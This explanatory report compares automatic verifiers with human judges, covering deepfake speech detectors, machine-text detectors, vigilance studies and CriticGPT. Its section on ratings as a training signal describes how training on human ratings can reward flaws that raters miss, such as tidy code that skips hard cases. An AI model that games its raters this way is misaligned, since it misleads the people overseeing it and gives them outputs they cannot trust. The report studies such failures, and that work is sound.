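# When machine verifiers see flaws that human judges cannot

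## What a machine verifier is and why people miss what it catches

A machine verifier is any automatic procedure that checks whether an output is flawed. The output may be a recording, an essay, a program or a proof, and the procedure may be a trained neural network or a short list of fixed rules. Simple verifiers, such as spelling checkers and compilers, have existed for decades. Newer ones catch flaws that careful people miss even with plenty of time to examine the same output.

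The streaming service Deezer had the polling firm Ipsos play three rock clips to 9,000 people in eight countries. Two were generated by software, and the third came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). Deezer (2025) reported that 97% of the listeners could not tell the difference. That figure is for the whole test, not for each clip. If passing meant classifying all three clips correctly, one in eight people would have passed by guessing at random, far more than the 3% who did. Many listeners probably tended to give the same wrong answers.

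Deezer also has software that flags such tracks. Terroy (2026) reported in *Deezer launches free AI music detector for users of major streaming platforms* that the company opened a free version to users of all the major services in June 2026. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 74% of streaming users think their playlists hold no fully AI-generated music, while Deezer's internal data show that 57% of people have some. The 57% presumably comes from the company's own detector. If so, it is based on tracks that the software flagged and nobody has confirmed by ear.

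In this report, the generator is the person, model or program whose output is being tested. An alarm is a verifier's report that an output is flawed or synthetic. Ground truth is the correct answer researchers use to score both people and verifiers.

Verifiers differ in how they work and what they return. A discriminator learns from labelled examples to tell two classes apart, such as real and synthetic speech, and typically returns only a score. A critic is a language model that reads an output and describes its errors in words. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic built at OpenAI. It took in a question and an answer and attached comments to quoted passages of the answer, so a reader could check them. A proof checker involves no training and accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules.

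### Measuring errors

The same error measures apply to people and machines. For example, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the ordinary work of a hospital breast-screening service over nine months. Here an alarm means the radiologist asked for further tests.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
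|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| No cancer | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all checked items that are flawed, here 50 in 100. The false-negative rate is the share of flawed items that raise no alarm, 15 of 50, or 30%. Recall is the share of flawed items that do raise an alarm, 35 of 50, or 70%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that raise an alarm, 10 of 50, or 20%. Precision is the share of alarms that are true, 35 of 45, or about 78%. Precision falls sharply when flaws are rare, even if the verifier stays the same.

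Most discriminators return a score, and the user picks the threshold above which an item is flagged. A lower threshold catches more flaws but also flags more sound items. Researchers therefore often report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false-positive and false-negative rates are equal. Another common measure, the AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the chance that the verifier scores a random flawed item above a random sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both measures are useful for comparing detectors, but neither gives the number of misses at the strict threshold that a bank or university might need.

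### Origin and correctness

People use verifiers to check whether a machine made something and to check whether it is correct. The two answers are independent, since a language model can write a valid proof and a programmer working alone can write a bug.

A synthetic recording is flawed only when it is presented as genuine, for instance when a caller passes off a cloned voice as somebody's relative. The Jerusalem Post reported that the AI band The Velvet Sundown had gathered around a million monthly listeners on Spotify before people learned of its synthetic origins. The flaw was the false implied claim about who had played the songs. Listeners care about that claim. In the survey that Wendel describes, 72% of streaming users wanted to know when their platform recommends fully AI-generated music.

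The difference matters because people can often check an alarm about correctness. If a critic points to a line of code, a programmer can run that line and watch it fail. An alarm about origin is usually a score, with nothing in the recording that a listener could check. A false alarm about origin can also harm the person who made the recording. *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* (Boisvert, 2026) argues that detectors meant to protect independent musicians are now hurting them this way.

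### Why people miss flaws

A discriminator receives a recording as numbers, typically 16,000 or more for each second of speech, and can detect regularities too faint for people to hear. Replaying the clip does not help a listener much if the ear misses the relevant detail every time. The resulting gap in accuracy can be large. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports 94.5% accuracy for a detector and 68.7% for people.

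A reader can see every word of a text and still miss a signal that lies in how often certain words appear. Suppose people use each of 20 particular words once per thousand words, and a generator uses each of them twice. In a 500-word essay, any one of those words would appear 0.5 times on average if a person wrote it and once if the generator did, a difference too small to raise suspicion. Together, the 20 words should appear about 10 times in a person's essay and 20 times in the generator's. If the words occur independently, 20 is about three standard deviations above what a person would produce. A program that counts words will find this easily, but a reader following the argument doesn't keep a running total.

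People also miss flaws because there is too much to check. Deezer reported in November 2025 that it was receiving roughly 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 2,500 hours of listening at three minutes a track. Hiring more listeners would solve only part of the problem, because people get worse at noticing things when they watch for a long time and when what they are watching for is rare.

The classic evidence on long watches comes from the Second World War. British airborne radar observers searching for submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more signals the longer they were on watch, and the Royal Air Force asked for a study. Norman Mackworth's clock experiment, published in 1948, reduced the job to its simplest form. In Shalev's account, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, participants watched a pointer that moved the same distance every second on a plain white surface, except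 that it skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements. They only had to report the skips, in sessions of up to two hours.

Performance fell after the first half hour and stayed low. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter written with tank crews in mind, puts the early loss at about 10 percent, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. A half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone message urging participants to try harder also restored it, but only for a while. Telling participants that an aircraft had entered a danger zone and that they should expect more signals had no effect.

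Psychologists still disagree about what declines. An observer may become less able to tell a skip from a normal step, which is a loss of sensitivity, or may demand more evidence before reporting a skip, which is a shift of criterion. With a stricter criterion, a tired reviewer would half-notice a flaw but let it through. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, traces the disagreement to 1963, when one pair of researchers found a stricter criterion and another found lower sensitivity. It also raises a third possibility, that people on a long watch sometimes stop attending to the display.

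People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Later experiments found the same effect with baggage images, road hazards and skin lesions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

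The mammograms in the table above show that trained professionals are affected too. The 30% miss rate comes from ordinary clinical work, where about 1% of cases showed cancer, even counting the planted ones. Evans and colleagues later had six of the fourteen radiologists read the same 100 images in a single laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and they missed 12%. Seven of the fifteen cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. A laboratory differs from a clinic in more than its base rate, though one would expect radiologists to try harder with what they take to be real patients. False positives were lower in the clinic, 20% against 27%, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the simplest textbook model, if the radiologists had missed more cancers in the clinic only because they were less willing to call a case cancer, false positives would have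 fallen to about 10%. They may therefore also have been worse at telling cancers from healthy cases there, but with only 50 healthy cases the evidence for this is weak.

The effect is also hard to remove, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes in reviewing earlier attempts. A program with a fixed threshold does not have this problem, because its false-negative rate on a given kind of flaw is the same whether the flaw appears in half the items or one in a thousand. All these experiments tested visual search, not reading, but it seems fairly safe to infer that someone reviewing code that is nearly always fine will miss flaws in the same way.

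Finally, a check may need knowledge that the reviewer lacks. McAleese and colleagues had contractors review model-written code into which other contractors had inserted bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took around fifty minutes per example. The model critics still caught many more of the bugs. From the human reviews, the researchers attributed the shortfall mostly to people making fewer comments, then to missing domain knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular Python library, and then to the difficulty of some bugs. Even here, missing knowledge mattered less than what looks more like limited effort. The reviewers were also ordinary contractors, and the researchers were certain that some people could beat the models.

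### Four cases, and where ground truth comes from

A flaw falls into one of four cases. Both people and the verifier may catch it, as with a robotic voice or a program that crashes at once, and then the verifier mostly saves time. The verifier alone may catch it, as with most of the music in Deezer's test. People alone may catch it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of long solutions with expert-annotated errors in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, and experts did better than the best models tested on some of the tasks. Those models were from early 2025, and newer ones may have closed some of the gaps. In the fourth case, both miss the flaw, so they agree and are both wrong. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that an output is sound, unless there is reason to think that people and the verifier fail on different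 things.

Sorting flaws into these cases requires ground truth, even for flaws that people do not notice. Expert annotation, as in *FindTheFlaws*, helps only when some expert can find the error, given enough time. Other sources of ground truth do not depend on anyone noticing the error.

The simplest way to know the right answer is to use material of known origin. Müller and Choong knew which clips were synthetic because they took them from collections that record each clip's source. This method can only settle questions of origin, and only for generators that the experimenters have samples from.

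Seeded flaws are errors that someone inserts on purpose, like the bugs in the OpenAI study, so that person knows where they are even when they are well hidden. They may differ from natural flaws. McAleese and colleagues say their inserted bugs were more severe on average, and harder for people to catch, than bugs already found in ordinary model output.

A machine can check software by running it and seeing whether it does what it should. A failing test shows that a bug exists, but a passing test covers only the inputs that someone tried. A formal proof covers every case, but it establishes only the statement written in the formal language, and a person still has to judge whether that statement means what everybody thinks it means.

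Later outcomes can also settle the matter, but slowly. In the mammogram study, biopsies confirmed the cancers, and cases counted as healthy if at least two years had passed with no sign of disease. Some of the cancer images were mammograms that a radiologist had read as negative one to two years before screening found the tumour, although the lesion was visible in hindsight.

### Ratings as a training signal

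Flaws that people miss do further harm when human judgements are used to train the generator. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is then trained to produce answers with high predicted ratings. A flaw that raters cannot detect does not lower an answer's rating, so training does not discourage it. If the flaw also makes the answer look better, as when tidy code skips the difficult case, training can encourage it.

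This had already happened to some degree with ChatGPT's data by 2024. McAleese and colleagues ran their critics over answers that human raters had marked "flawless" and found hundreds of errors, most of them in tasks that did not involve code, even though the critics had trained on code. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that did not exist.

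## How detectors catch synthetic speech that listeners accept

A speech detector is a discriminator that scores how likely it is that a machine produced the voice in a recording. Much of the early research aimed to protect telephone banking and other services that recognise customers by voice. Since 2015, teams in the ASVspoof challenges have competed to tell genuine speech from synthetic speech in collections that the organisers release. Detectors usually do better than people on such collections, but part of their lead came from an accidental feature of the data, and the lead can disappear when the speech comes from an unfamiliar generator.

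### From waveform to verdict

Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019), in *ASV spoof 2019*, describe two baseline detectors. The first cuts the waveform into overlapping frames of 20 milliseconds and measures how much energy each frame has at each frequency. It adds up the energy in 20 evenly spaced frequency bands, takes logarithms, and applies a cosine transform, which gives 20 coefficients describing the shape of the spectrum. It also computes how fast each coefficient is changing and how fast that rate is changing, which gives 60 numbers per frame. The second works the same way but uses a "constant-Q" analysis, which separates low frequencies more finely.

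The classifier is a pair of Gaussian mixture models. Each describes a cloud of data points as a sum of 512 bell-shaped clusters. The designers fitted one model to genuine speech and the other to synthetic speech. The score of a new recording X is then

score(X) = log p(X | genuine) − log p(X | synthetic),

which is positive if the recording fits the genuine speech better. Neither model contains a rule about what a fake sounds like, so everything depends on the labelled examples.

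Newer detectors replace the hand-designed coefficients with a pretrained speech encoder such as wav2vec 2.0, a neural network trained on unlabelled speech. During training, stretches of a recording are hidden, and the network has to pick the right content for each gap from several candidates. One version, XLS-R, was trained on 436,000 hours of speech in many languages, according to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026). Such an encoder typically turns every 20 milliseconds of sound into several hundred numbers.

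The classifier that follows the encoder can be very simple. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, left a similar encoder unchanged, averaged its output over time, and trained only a small classifier on top. With the best settings, this system had an equal error rate under 2% on the ASVspoof 2019 data. A more elaborate classifier, AASIST, treats regions of time and frequency as the nodes of a graph and learns which ones to compare. It can therefore use mismatches between distant parts of the signal, such as those between the high harmonics and the rhythm of the speech at lower frequencies.

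The last step is setting the threshold, which equal error rates can make look easier than it is. Singh and colleagues tested a detector built from XLS-R and AASIST on Maya1, a recent speech generator, and got an equal error rate of 19.57%. When they set the threshold so that only 1% of the fakes got through, the detector flagged 73.62% of the genuine speech. A threshold that works on one collection may also be wrong for another, a problem that *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (2026) discusses.

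### The traces and why the ear misses them

Much of the evidence detectors use seems to come from the step where a speech generator turns its internal description of the speech into a waveform. The synthetic speech in the ASVspoof 2019 collection comes from 19 systems, labelled A01 to A19. Two of them, A10 and A11, share a text-to-speech model and differ only in how they produce the waveform. A10 uses a neural network called WaveRNN, and A11 uses an older algorithm called Griffin-Lim. The constant-Q baseline had an equal error rate of 15.16% on A10 and 0.08% on A11.

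Singh and colleagues describe the traces that newer generators should leave. MeloTTS builds its waveform by repeatedly stretching a coarse signal into a finer one, which tends to produce faint periodic patterns at high frequencies and phases that are too regular. (A component's phase is its position in its cycle at a given moment.) Maya1 produces speech as a sequence of codes from a fixed set, so the sound contains rounding errors. The codes also come at three different rates, so the rhythm and fine detail can become misaligned. The researchers inferred these traces from how the generators work and did not isolate and measure each one. They call the signatures of modern systems poorly understood.

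Human hearing is badly suited to finding the flaws in synthetic speech. The ear sorts sound into bands that get wider towards the top of the frequency range, so it blurs fine detail there, and it is fairly insensitive to phase. Louder speech also masks faint irregularities. A detector with evenly spaced bands gives the top of the range as much weight as the bottom.

Listeners also pay attention to other features. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, asked 529 people to judge whether clips in English or Mandarin were real or fake and to explain their answers. People mentioned pauses, intonation and pronunciation whether they were right or wrong. Those who replayed clips more did no better, and hearing five labelled fakes beforehand raised a confidence-weighted accuracy score by less than four points.

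Listeners can hear some of the difference when they have something to compare the clip with. In that study, people who heard one clip at a time were right 70% of the time, while those who heard a genuine and a synthetic version of the same sentence picked out the fake 86% of the time. In the standard model of such judgments, having two clips to choose between would by itself raise accuracy only to about 78%, so hearing the same sentence in both probably helped. A detector gets something like this comparison from its training data, which a person answering the phone usually lacks.

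### The 2026 listening study

Müller and Choong ran the largest comparison of people and a detector, using an online game. Each round played one English clip, genuine half the time. Participants could replay it before answering, and then saw the right answer and the detector's. The game collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people, and the fakes came from 138 systems. People correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the genuine clips, while the detector was right 94.5% of the time overall. The game played the harder fakes more often, so people would probably have done somewhat better on an even mix.

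Practice helped a little. Accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people past their fifteenth round, and it levelled off after about 20. Age and native language made almost no difference.

The type of generator mattered more:

| Type of generator | People correct | Detector correct |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial services | 61.3% | above 90% |
| Language models that write audio codes | 65.9% | 83.7% |
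| Older text-to-spectrogram systems | 75.4% | above 90% |
| Flow matching, which turns noise into speech in steps | 76.8% | above 90% |
| Systems from the ASVspoof 5 collection | 85.9% | above 90% |

The detector's accuracy also fell to 84.7% on diffusion systems, so the abstract is wrong to claim over 94.5% "across all conditions". That figure is an average. Müller and Choong suggest passing clips to people when the detector is uncertain. For speech from language models, this would help only if people and the detector failed on different clips, because people's average accuracy is also much lower on that speech.

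The researchers' main finding is that listeners have become worse at recognising genuine speech. *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021) describes an earlier version of the game, played by 472 people. By the later paper's count, they correctly identified 72.9% of fakes and 72.7% of genuine clips. Since then, accuracy on genuine clips has dropped by 8.6 points, while accuracy on fakes has hardly changed. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the artefacts of synthesis but have become more suspicious of everything.

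This seems only partly right. If people had only become readier to answer "fake", they would also have caught more of the fakes. On the standard model, the 2021 listeners would have caught about 80% of the fakes had they been as suspicious as the 2026 listeners, who caught 71.2%. So people also seem to have become worse at telling the two apart, presumably because the fakes got better. The genuine clips changed too. In 2021 they all came from ASVspoof 2019, which uses clean studio recordings, while the 2026 game drew on several collections, including one of public figures recorded under uncontrolled conditions. Some of those clips may have sounded odd. Growing distrust is plausible, but playing the same genuine clips to listeners in different years would be a firmer test.

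The detector's 94.5% score could partly reflect training on the test clips or similar speech. Most of the fakes came from two public collections, ASVspoof 5 and MLAAD, and the genuine clips were also public. The detector, an in-house model combining wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, was trained on "a mix of public and internal data". The paper does not name the public data or state whether it excluded the test clips or other speech from the same generators.

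A detector's performance can depend heavily on whether its training data resembles the speech it is tested on. Mai and colleagues trained one set of detectors on the same voices and the same type of generator as their test clips, and these separated real from fake perfectly. Detectors trained on other data had an AUROC of 0.25, which is worse than guessing, because they tended to rate genuine clips as more synthetic than the fakes. People scored 0.74 on the same test. Both sets of detectors used an older design without a pretrained encoder, so a modern detector's performance would probably drop less on unfamiliar speech.

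Müller also has a commercial tie to Resemble AI, which he lists as an affiliation alongside the Fraunhofer research institute. The company sells synthetic voices of the kind that people in the study found hardest to detect. The researchers released every judgment with the detector's answer, so others can recheck the accuracy figures, though they can't check what the detector was trained on.

### What listeners notice without reporting it

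A yes-or-no answer may understate what people hear. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 listeners marked the stretches that sounded artificial in 20 clips. Five clips were genuine, five were fully synthetic, and ten mixed the two. The researchers divided each clip into 0.2-second windows and checked which ones people had marked. Listeners marked only 8.3% of the windows in fully synthetic clips, compared with 3.6% in genuine ones. In the mixed clips they marked 29.3% of the synthetic windows, perhaps because the genuine speech gave them something to compare the synthetic speech with.

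The same listeners also rated how mechanical, expressive and clear each clip sounded, among other qualities. Genuine speech scored highest, mixed clips lower, and fully synthetic speech lowest, by a little over a point on a five-point scale. Erscoi and Kinnunen conclude that listeners could distinguish the clips implicitly even though their explicit judgments failed. Neither telling some listeners that a malicious actor was targeting the platform nor labelling a clip as coming from a verified source reliably changed their accuracy.

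The 8.3% is not comparable with the 71.2% in the listening game, because this scoring gives almost no credit to somebody who suspects a whole clip but marks only one bad second of it. When the researchers pooled the marks, all five fully synthetic clips were classed as "partially synthetic", so people had noticed something in them. The ratings may also reflect ordinary sound quality in a very small set of clips. Still, it may be worth asking people how mechanical a voice sounds as well as whether it is fake.

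### Fakes that people hear and detectors miss

Wang and colleagues also tested people on the ASVspoof 2019 speech. They asked 1,145 participants to imagine working in a bank's call centre and to rate each voice from 1 (certainly a machine) to 10 (certainly a human). They warned participants that rejecting too many real customers would bring complaints. Each synthetic system received about 1,200 ratings.

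| System | Constant-Q baseline, equal error rate | Even-band baseline, equal error rate | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| A10 | 15.16% | 18.97% | rated it almost like genuine speech |
| A11 | 0.08% | 0.12% | heard it much more easily than A10 |
| A13 | 26.15% | 9.57% | heard it easily |
| A17 | 19.62% | 7.71% | heard it easily |

System A10 fooled both listeners and the baseline detectors. Listeners judged its voices as similar to the real speaker as genuine recordings were (p = 0.81), though very slightly less human (p = 0.012). A13 and A17 fooled the baseline detectors, but people had little trouble with them. Both systems filter an existing waveform instead of building a new one, which none of the systems in the training data did. The detectors had learned to recognize the artifacts of other methods, and a voice could sound plainly wrong to a listener without containing any of those artifacts.

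Unfamiliar systems also raised the overall error rate. The constant-Q baseline had an equal error rate of 0.43% on the development data, whose fakes came from the same six systems as the training data. The rate was 9.57% on the evaluation set, where 11 of the 13 systems were new, but it was still close to zero on the two systems that had appeared in training.

These gaps vary from detector to detector. In the 2021 game, Müller and colleagues' neural network, which works on the raw waveform, identified A13 more than 95% of the time, as people did. It had trouble with A07, which people found easier and the constant-Q baseline had caught without error. The researchers suggest that A07 was hard because its waveform generator had trained against a discriminator, which would push it to remove traces a machine could find.

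### The silence shortcut

Some of the detectors' success on ASVspoof 2019 came from silence in the recordings rather than from the voice. Genuine clips tend to begin and end with a noticeable silence, while most synthetic clips start almost at once. Developers of text-to-speech systems usually trim the silence from their training recordings, so the systems don't produce it. The silence is a shortcut, meaning an accidental feature of the data that predicts the label.

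Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, trained a small network on only the length of each clip's opening silence, and it still had an equal error rate of 15.1%. The researchers then cut the silence from both ends of the clips to see how much real detectors relied on it. One network's error rate rose from 7.35% on the untouched test clips to 35.32% on the trimmed ones. When they trimmed the training clips too, the error rate of RawNet2, an official baseline of the 2021 challenge, rose from 3.6% to 15.5%.

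Trimming silence removes its length as a cue, but it also removes faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a generator may fail to imitate. A detector can legitimately use these, though a listener would not hear them. The researchers therefore also gave their networks random 2.4-second slices of untrimmed audio, which hid the length of the silence but often left some of it in. Error rates rose from under 9% to between 19% and 25%. Shorter clips are harder to classify anyway, but the result suggests that the length of the silence mattered.

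In the 2021 game, a detector that could use the silence as a shortcut was right 95% of the time, and people were right 80% of the time. With the silence trimmed, the detector and the participants performed about equally well, although their accuracy on a given system differed by about ten points on average. Müller and Choong give the detector's 2021 accuracy as 95.5% and describe it as stable since then. The 2021 figure appears to come from the version that used the shortcut. If so, comparing it with the 2026 figure is a poor way to measure progress. They do not mention whether they trimmed silence in 2026.

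Elabid and Arar returned to the problem in November 2026 with a modern encoder. They measured a median opening silence of 0.77 seconds in genuine clips and 0.05 seconds in synthetic ones. They trained a separate classifier on each of the encoder's 12 layers, and trimming silence from only the test clips raised the error rate at every layer, by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points. The rise was smallest at the fourth layer, where the error rate went from 1.48% to 7.75%. When they trimmed the training clips as well, it was 5.99%. So even at that layer the detector relied partly on silence, though it kept most of its accuracy without it. At the first layer, the error rate rose more, from 3.15% with silence to 15.97% when they trimmed both sets of clips.

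The damage varied widely across systems. Errors on A10, the voice that people could barely tell from a real one, rose by 16.7 to 24.3 points, while errors on A17 fell slightly. The detector had therefore relied heavily on silence to catch A10, where its advantage over human listeners had seemed greatest.

The cue also failed when Elabid and Arar tested a classifier that used only silence on In-the-Wild, the collection of public figures' voices. It did no better than guessing. The fakes there had slightly longer opening silences than the genuine clips. Researchers found this shortcut by noticing an odd pattern in the data, and more systematic tests now exist.

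### Recordings from outside the laboratory

To test detectors on fakes that people have actually circulated, *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected material from social media and from users of a detection platform, including 56.5 hours of audio. The AUROC of leading open-source audio detectors was 48% lower than on earlier benchmarks. If that is a relative drop from a nearly perfect score, the detectors were close to guessing. Commercial detectors and models retrained on the new material did better, but neither matched forensic analysts. The analysts presumably had instruments and time to examine the recordings, so we can't infer much about ordinary listeners from their results.

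Detectors have improved since then, at least on public test sets. *Teffic-Audio* (July 2026) reported an equal error rate of 1.454% across 14 such sets for a detector trained only on open data. Its designers distorted the training audio in many ways, and their experiments indicate that this mattered for the difficult cases. *DetectZoo* (2026) measured equal error rates on In-the-Wild of 1.2% for the best detector and 12.8% for another with the same family of encoder. In-the-Wild dates from 2022, though, so a low error rate there is weak evidence that a detector can catch voices made in 2026.

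Results on newer generators are much less reassuring. Singh and colleagues tested three open detectors on speech from three systems released in 2024 and 2025, and equal error rates ranged from 7% to 36%. No detector was best on all three systems. The one built on Whisper, a speech-recognition model, did best on MeloTTS and worst on Maya1, while one based on XLS-R had an error rate of 7% on Dia2 and 27% on MeloTTS. The researchers work for UncovAI and report that its commercial detector was nearly perfect on all three. They give only its F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one threshold, and do not describe its training data, so the comparison is hard to assess.

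*What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (October 2026) shows the same unevenness within a single detector. Its clips combined synthetic speech with genuine background sound. A detector based on XLS-R had equal error rates of 4.61% on speech from MLAAD and 4.08% on speech from ASVspoof 5, the two collections that supplied most of the fakes in the 2026 listening study. On speech from another source, SoulX, its rate was 36.7%, and a detector built on a large audio-language model reached 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

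## How detectors recognise machine-written text

A detector that does better than a human reader must be using patterns in word choice that come from the way language models write, because text has no equivalent of the fine acoustic detail that speech detectors use and listeners miss.

### How a language model picks its next word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, describe the steps. The model takes in the text so far and gives each token i in its vocabulary a score ℓ(i). A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

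p(i) = exp(ℓ(i)) / Σ exp(ℓ(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again.

Developers can restrict which tokens a model samples from. Top-k sampling allows only the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling allows the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, such as 96%, so the group shrinks when one token is nearly certain and grows when many are plausible.

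Machine-written text tends to consist of words that a language model rates as probable, whereas people sometimes choose less expected ones. Likelihood-based detectors run a passage through a language model and record how probable each word was, given the words before it. The simplest ones combine the results into a total and apply a threshold. GLTR, a tool from 2019, finds each word's rank in the model's list of predictions and counts how many came first, how many came second to fifth, and so on. DetectGPT makes small changes to a passage and checks how its probability changes. As Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) explain in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a model's own text tends to sit near a local peak in probability, so most changes make it less probable.

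A trained classifier is a discriminator for text, and it may learn to rely on word frequency, sentence structure or an accidental pattern in its training data. Watermarking requires the company that runs the model to alter the random choice of words so that the text carries a hidden pattern, which anyone with a secret key can test for.

### The decoding trade-off

Developers restrict the draw to make the text read better. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) showed that this can also make the text easier for a machine to recognise. They generated passages with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, using top-k sampling with 40 tokens, nucleus sampling at 96%, and no restriction. For each method they trained a classifier on about 250,000 generated passages and 250,000 from the web. The classifier was built on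 BERT, a language model designed for analysing text. The web passages came from the same kind of pages as GPT-2's training data, so differences in topic or genre gave the classifier little help.

The human judges were university students who had gone through ten examples as a group. They saw the first 16 tokens of a passage and guessed whether a machine had written it, then saw twice as much and guessed again, and so on until they had read all 192 tokens.

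| How GPT-2 drew each token | People correct | Classifier correct | Classifier AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 40 likeliest | 64% | 88% | 0.99 |
| Nucleus sampling at 96% | 77% | 81% | 0.89 |
| From all tokens | 71% | 79% | 0.92 |

Top-40 text was the hardest for people to detect and the easiest for the classifier. The classifier's 88% accuracy understates how easy this text was to detect. Most of its errors on this text were machine passages that it labelled as human, and an AUROC of 0.99 suggests that a better threshold would have raised accuracy to around 95%.

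Unrestricted sampling produces errors that people notice. At any point in a text, most of GPT-2's 50,000 tokens would be poor continuations. Each has a tiny probability, but together they come up fairly often. If the chance of a clearly wrong word were 2% at each step, a passage of 192 tokens would contain at least one 98% of the time. One such word can make a sentence incoherent or false, which can be enough for a reader to recognise the passage as machine-written. The students correctly identified one generated passage that described Atlanta as the "information hub of the nation's capital".

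Sampling from only the 40 most likely tokens removes most of the blunders, but also many of the unusual words that people use. Ippolito and colleagues found that the 500 most common first tokens accounted for 80% of passage openings in top-40 text, while it took at least 1,100 to reach the same share in human writing and the other two kinds of machine text. Each word is a sensible choice, so no sentence looks wrong, and the surplus of common words shows up only when they are counted. A much simpler classifier that counted words and ignored their order was right 79% of the time on top-40 text, but only about 60% on the other two kinds.

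The pattern is less clear for the other two methods. People did slightly better on nucleus text than on unrestricted text, but with only 50 machine passages of each kind, the difference may be due to chance. The classifier's accuracy was lowest on unrestricted text, but its AUROC was lowest on nucleus text. The evidence for a trade-off therefore comes mainly from the top-40 result.

The same experiment showed that a classifier trained on one kind of machine text can fail on another. The one trained on top-40 text scored 43.8% on unrestricted text, where guessing would give 50%. Since half the passages were human, it must have flagged human writing about 12 percentage points more often than machine writing. It had presumably learned that a shortage of rare words indicates a machine, and unrestricted GPT-2 text has no such shortage. The classifier trained on nucleus text did much better, scoring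 78% to 81% on all three kinds of text.

Results also depend on which human text researchers use for comparison. GLTR's designers reported an AUROC of 0.87, but Ippolito and colleagues got 0.52 with the same method on top-40 text and no more than 0.56 on the other machine text they tested. GLTR's human passages came from children's books, scientific abstracts and newspapers, so its classifier may partly have been using genre as a shortcut, like the silence in the ASVspoof recordings.

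Ippolito and colleagues expected the gap between people and detectors to keep growing, but their data gave some reason to doubt this. Untrained online workers were right only about half the time on the longest passages, while the students averaged 71% and the best students reached 85% or more.

### Readers who have learned the signs

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) returned to the question with chatbots from 2024. They hired people to judge 300 non-fiction articles in five batches. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. In two of the batches, the researchers also disguised the machine articles.

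In the first batch, four readers who never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the machine articles and 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, yet their average confidence was 4 out of 5. Five readers who used the models heavily for writing and editing flagged 93% of the machine articles and about 3% of the human ones. These five then judged all the batches without training or feedback, and their majority vote was wrong on only 1 of the 300 articles.

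Voting explains part of that record. Each of the five readers was right between 79% and 96% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote should fail on one or two articles in 300, which is about what happened. One reader, who relied too heavily on informality as a sign of a human author, caught only 17% of the articles from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of that model's disguised articles.

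The researchers identified their first expert because that person scored almost perfectly in a trial. They then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, and all four did well too. This is fairly good evidence that experience matters, though five people are too few to show how common the skill is among heavy users.

The experts cited words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", as well as formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that journalists keep writing "says" where a chatbot varies the verb. The non-experts often looked for the wrong things. They treated any fancy word as a sign of a machine. People make more grammatical errors than machines, but the non-experts expected them to make fewer.

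If Russell and colleagues had tested only the four non-experts, they might have concluded that people cannot see the difference. But five people had learned to spot the signs through ordinary work. A claim that people cannot see a flaw therefore needs a test on the people with the most relevant experience. Experience won't reveal everything, though. Players of the 2026 speech game stopped improving at about 71% despite constant feedback. Chatbot prose may be easier to detect because chatbots have habits of style that regular users see every day.

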